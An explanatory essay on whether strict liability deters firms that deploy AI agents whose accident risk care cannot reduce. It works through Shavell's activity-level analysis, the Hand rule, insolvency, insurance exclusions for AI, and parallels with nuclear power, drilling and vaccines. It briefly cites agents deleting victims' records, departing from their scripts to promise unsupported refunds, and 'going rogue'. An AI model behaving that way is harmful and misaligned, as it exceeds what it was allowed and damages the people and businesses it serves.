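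## Whether liability still deters when care cannot lower the risk

If the hotel can't name a missing precaution, its negligence claim fails, but it would still recover damages under strict liability. Supporters of strict liability often argue that the prospect of paying damages also makes firms safer. A firm that has already taken every useful precaution seems to have nothing left to change, but economists reply that it can still use the agent less or fund research into controlling it.

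### Care and activity

The standard analysis comes from the Harvard economist Steven Shavell. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, compared the two rules by how well they encourage people to reduce accident losses, and Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, surveys the theory that followed. Suppose a firm runs *z* tasks and spends *x* on care for each. The chance of an accident is *p*(*x*), which falls as care rises, and an accident does harm *h*. Then

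total cost = *z* × (*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*)

The best level of care minimizes the combined cost of care and expected accidents, and a task is worth running only if its benefit exceeds that combined cost. Under strict liability, the firm pays for both, so it has reason to choose the right level of care and to run only worthwhile tasks. Under negligence, a firm that takes proper care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. It will therefore run any task worth more than the cost of care, and strangers bear the remaining risk.

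The usual test of proper care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which a barge broke loose in New York harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of an accident without it (P) and the loss an accident would cause (L). Under the Hand rule, leaving out the precaution is negligent if

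B < P × L

If a precaution only reduces the risk, P is the size of the reduction. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance per task of doing $2 million in harm, and a review step would halve that chance. The step prevents an average of $100 in harm per task, so skipping it is negligent if it costs $60 but not if it costs $140.

### When no precaution helps

Now suppose nobody can control the agent, so *p* stays the same however much the firm spends. No precaution has any benefit, so the firm can't be negligent for leaving one out. Under a negligence rule it will run every task that is worth anything to it, but under strict liability it will run only those worth more than *p* × *h*.

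Research can also lower *p* for future tasks. A strictly liable firm that halves the risk in the example saves $100 on every later task. Under negligence, the firm saves nothing and may lose money, because courts can now expect it to use the new precaution. But rivals can often copy safety research, so even a strictly liable firm may do too little of it. Krook also notes that developers' researchers are already trying to stop people from tricking models past their safeguards. Making developers liable would help only if more money or time would produce better results.

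A constant *p* is an extreme case, since developers have made some kinds of harm much rarer. The argument about activity still applies to the risk that remains after reasonable care. There may also be useful precautions that no court would notice, such as reading the logs patiently. Shavell (2024) argues that strict liability encourages these too, while negligence encourages only those that courts can effectively police.

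Judging the agent's conduct by a clerk's standard would make negligence work more like strict liability. Shavell discusses a driver who swerves because of a sneeze. The driver can control how attentive he generally is but not every moment at the wheel, and a court mostly sees what happened in the moment. A travel firm can likewise control how it sets up its agent but not everything the agent does. If courts look only at the deletion, they will sometimes find a careful firm negligent, and the firm will have to consider that expected liability when it decides how much to use the agent.

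### A task worth $150

Suppose the task with the $2 million risk is worth $150 to the firm and no precaution would help. A 1 in 10,000 chance of $2 million in harm is an expected harm of $200, so running the task causes an expected net loss of $50. Over 10,000 such tasks, the firm gains $1.5 million and strangers lose $2 million on average.

Under negligence, the firm can run the task without being liable for the harm, because it has taken every worthwhile precaution. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay $200 in damages for a task worth $150, so it stops using the agent. If research then halves the risk, the expected harm falls to $100 and the task becomes worth running. The firm therefore has a reason to pay for the research even after it has stopped using the agent.

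A court could in principle get the same result from the Hand rule by counting not running the agent as a precaution. The burden of that precaution is the lost $150, which is less than the expected harm of $200, so running the agent would be negligent. Courts rarely reason this way. Shavell suggests they would struggle to work out how much of an activity is best and how much of it the defendant did.

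Strict liability stops working if the firm can't pay. A firm with assets of $500,000 can lose no more than that, so its expected liability is $50 a task. It runs the task, keeps an expected $100, and leaves any victim to bear three quarters of the loss. It won't choose to buy full insurance, because most of the premium would cover losses it could escape through bankruptcy. In this example, any firm with assets below $1.5 million will run the task.

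Full compulsory insurance restores the $200 cost if the insurer estimates the risk correctly and charges by the task. If the firm instead pays a flat annual premium, running another task does not raise its premium, so it will run too many. Shavell warns that compulsory insurance can make firms careless when insurers cannot observe their precautions. That danger largely disappears when precautions do not lower the risk, although an insured firm may still have too little reason to do research.

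Another remedy is a tax of $200 a task, which even a poor firm could pay. But the government would have to know the risk in advance. If the true risk were 1 in 100,000, the right tax would be $20, and a tax of $200 would stop a useful task.

In the earlier booking example, by contrast, no travel firm would give up its agent to save an expected 20 cents a booking. If the firm has no useful precaution or research left to pay for, strict liability compensates the hotel without changing the firm's behavior. Compensating victims this way also costs money, and Shavell cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar they receive. The case for making a careful travel firm pay therefore has to rest mainly on fairness.

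### Complications

Some harms are too large for anyone to pay for. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that commercial insurers will cover at most about $20 billion for one company. A developer that could lose no more than that would face only a tenth of the expected cost of a $200 billion disaster. Trout thinks the government could insure such risks and charge developers premiums. In 2025 he judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly pay $20 billion, that smaller startups probably couldn't, and that OpenAI and Anthropic might have to raise the money from investors. Those last two have grown a great deal since then, so for ordinary accidents, inability to pay is more of a problem with small developers and deployers.

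A flaw in a widely used model could also do great harm to many people at once. Franzoni (2015), in *Liability law and uncertainty spreading*, finds negligence preferable when harms are correlated and victims are numerous, because each victim then bears a small part of a loss that would otherwise fall on one company. However, this result concerns who can best bear the uncertainty, and leaving the loss with victims gives a careful developer no reason to limit use of the model.

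It may also be impossible to prove who caused a harm. Suppose that agents from five firms had access to a victim's records and each is equally likely to have deleted them. Courts usually hold a firm liable only if it more likely than not caused the harm. Each firm's probability is only 20%, so none would pay, and all of them could know this in advance. Shavell describes an alternative in which each firm pays in proportion to the probability that it was the cause, which would be $400,000 each for a $2 million loss. This rule preserves the right incentives if courts can estimate the probabilities, but if they divide the loss by market share, a safe agent costs its owner as much as a reckless one. Excusing unforeseeable accidents weakens deterrence in a similar way. If courts excused a third of accidents, expected liability in the earlier example would drop from $200 to about $133, and the task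 would go ahead.

Splitting liability along the chain can discourage research. Suppose the developer and the deployer each pay half of the damages. Research costing the developer $60 a task would cut the expected harm by $100, but the developer would save only $50, so it would not do the research alone. The deployer could agree to share the cost, and Shavell shows that people who act together make the right choice. Such an agreement is realistic between two large firms, but much less so between a developer and thousands of small customers.

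Finally, a task may benefit people who don't pay for it. If the $150 task also brings $80 in benefits to others, it is worth $230, and strict liability stops a useful task. Herbosch regards uncaptured benefits as one of the few distinct problems AI poses for liability law. The natural remedy is a public subsidy of $80. Excusing the firm from liability is also a subsidy, but the people whose records the agent destroys pay for it.

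### Nuclear plants, oil wells and vaccines

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) treats nuclear power as the closest parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. American utilities largely refused to build commercial reactors without affordable insurance, so the prospect of liability reduced construction. To get reactors built, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required utilities to carry insurance, capped their liability and provided government backing for further losses. Insurers formed a pool, American Nuclear Insurers, to share the risk. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) takes such arrangements as a sign that private insurance alone cannot cover harm on this scale.

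The pool inspects each plant and can add a surcharge based on what its inspectors find. According to Trout, these surcharges correlate with the government regulator's reports and with the industry's safety index. He also cites a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years. The latest government-commissioned study at the time had estimated one in 20,000 reactor-years. A 1992 review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

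This is good evidence that insurers can price a rare disaster with very little data, but much weaker evidence that their surcharges made plants safer, because a government regulator was inspecting the same plants and could shut them down.

Oil and gas drilling provides better evidence about conduct. In the early 2000s Texas began requiring drillers to post bonds or other financial security, which made it harder to escape cleanup costs through bankruptcy. The economist Judson Boomhower found that some small producers, mostly ones with poor environmental records, left the industry and that environmental outcomes improved. Trout cites this as evidence that mandatory insurance can improve outcomes. The finding fits the example well, since firms that could no longer leave others to bear the harm stopped operating. But drillers can also take more care, so the study doesn't show what would happen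 if care were useless.

Oil tankers are a less clear case. Spills in American waters fell sharply after the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 increased shipowners' liability, but the same law also began to phase in double hulls.

Vaccines show the danger of reducing a useful activity. In the 1980s several manufacturers stopped making whooping cough vaccine for the American market as lawsuits mounted, and doctors faced shortages. Vaccination also protects people who haven't had the vaccine, a benefit that manufacturers can't charge for. Congress responded in 1986 by creating the no-fault fund for vaccine injuries and restricting lawsuits.

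Evidence from these industries suggests that firms change how much of an activity they do when liability changes. It is harder to show that liability also led them to invent better ways of controlling a risk.

### What insurers are doing about AI agents

Until recently many businesses had "silent" AI cover: their policies didn't mention AI and so might pay for harm it caused. Insurers are now adding exclusions for AI. In 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion in policies covering directors' liability and professional errors, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, offers three narrower exclusions for generative AI. LaPorte reports in *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* (2026) that state regulators have approved more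 than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from standard liability policies, and that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers are among those with approval.

An insurer may have approval for an exclusion without using it. When Insurance Journal asked in July 2026, a Verisk vice president who had helped write the wording didn't know how many insurers had adopted it. A lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes expected rapid adoption, but said some insurers might cover the risk for a higher premium because broad exclusions make policies less attractive.

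The changes already affect agents. Risk Management Magazine's *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* (2026) says that insurers increasingly deny claims when an autonomous model departs from its script, for example by promising refunds that the company's contract doesn't support. Cyber insurers have been slower to exclude AI, according to Maschke, Nelson and Simek's *Artificial Intelligence Exclusions Are Creeping into Insurance*. But a cyber policy may define an attacker in a way that doesn't obviously include an AI agent acting on its own, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (August 2026). Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* warns that a company may end up with several policies, none of which fully covers it.

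An insurance exclusion can strengthen or weaken deterrence. A rich firm that loses its cover has to pay for accidents itself, which gives it more reason to limit what its agents do. A poor firm still risks only what it owns, and its victims lose the insurance money. A firm that doesn't know about the exclusion won't change its behavior. Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to give underwriters evidence for pricing AI risk, says that most businesses with exclusions don't know about them (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). She also says that standard cybersecurity controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. She has a commercial interest in these claims, but if the figure is roughly right, insurers can't price agents by reusing their old checklists.

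Insurers are also starting to sell separate AI policies. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports limits of $2 million to $50 million and annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. The travel firm's 100,000 bookings have an expected cost of $20,000 a year, well within the range of premiums. The $2 million accident would also fit within the limits, but insuring 10,000 such tasks would require a premium of at least $2 million. An insurer charging a few hundred dollars must believe the risk is far smaller or be covering very few tasks.

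A startup called Harbor plans to monitor all of a company's agents, block bad decisions before they take effect and insure the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). This gives it a direct financial reason to find out which controls work. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, expects insurers to improve conduct most when they cover catastrophic harm to outsiders, but doubts that this market will develop unless governments require developers to buy the cover. His review of other industries gives some reason for caution. Insurers have generally done well with dangers they knew about, but before September 11, 2001, they included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge.

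### Slower deployment and hidden incidents

The most common objection to strict liability is that it will keep useful agents off the market. In the simple example, it stops only tasks that do more harm than good. In practice, it will also stop some worthwhile tasks, because some of the benefits go to people other than the firm that would be liable, and courts sometimes blame the wrong firm or award too much. It is less clear whether strict liability would also slow innovation. Trout describes the evidence on product liability as mixed, since more liability sometimes encourages innovation and sometimes discourages it. If the concern is that firms don't receive all the benefits, subsidizing the valuable uses makes more sense than exempting every use from liability.

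Hiding incidents is a more serious problem. Suppose a firm's agent does $2 million in harm, and the victim has a one in four chance of finding out whose agent it was. If the firm reports the accident, it pays $2 million. If it keeps quiet, it expects to pay $500,000. Shavell's solution is to set damages at the harm divided by the chance of catching the injurer. A firm that concealed this accident would then owe $8 million if caught, while one that reported it would owe $2 million. At exactly $8 million, the firm expects to pay the same amount either way, so damages for concealment have to be somewhat higher to make reporting cheaper.

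Higher damages won't deter a firm with only $500,000 from hiding the accident, because it expects to lose $125,000 by hiding it and everything by reporting it. Compulsory insurance gives the firm a reason to report, since the insurer pays the claim but can refuse if the firm conceals the accident. Trout acknowledges that insurers have sometimes encouraged clients to avoid liability by hiding information. He thinks liability without fault gives them less reason to do so, because a firm gains nothing in court by concealing evidence that it was careless. A firm can still gain by concealing that it owned the agent, so deterrence also depends on logs and registration that let victims identify the owner.

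### What data would settle the matter

Nobody yet has good figures on how firms change their use of agents when liability changes. Accident counts aren't enough, because they may fall when a firm runs fewer tasks, takes more care or reports less. Researchers would need the number of tasks each firm's agents ran, what those agents could access, and every accident that victims or insurers reported, including those the firm did not disclose. They would also need to know how much developers spent on control research, and whether that research made later models safer on tasks it had not covered.

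Researchers could start to test this with the new insurance exclusions. Policies renew at different times of year, so some firms will lose their AI cover months before similar firms do. Researchers could compare the two groups during those months, after checking that the firms know about the change. If firms that lose cover withdraw agents from dangerous tasks but the accident rate on the remaining tasks stays the same, liability is deterring only by reducing risky activity. If the rate on comparable tasks also falls, the firms still had useful precautions to take. If firms disclose fewer accidents while victims report as many as before, liability is leading them to conceal accidents.
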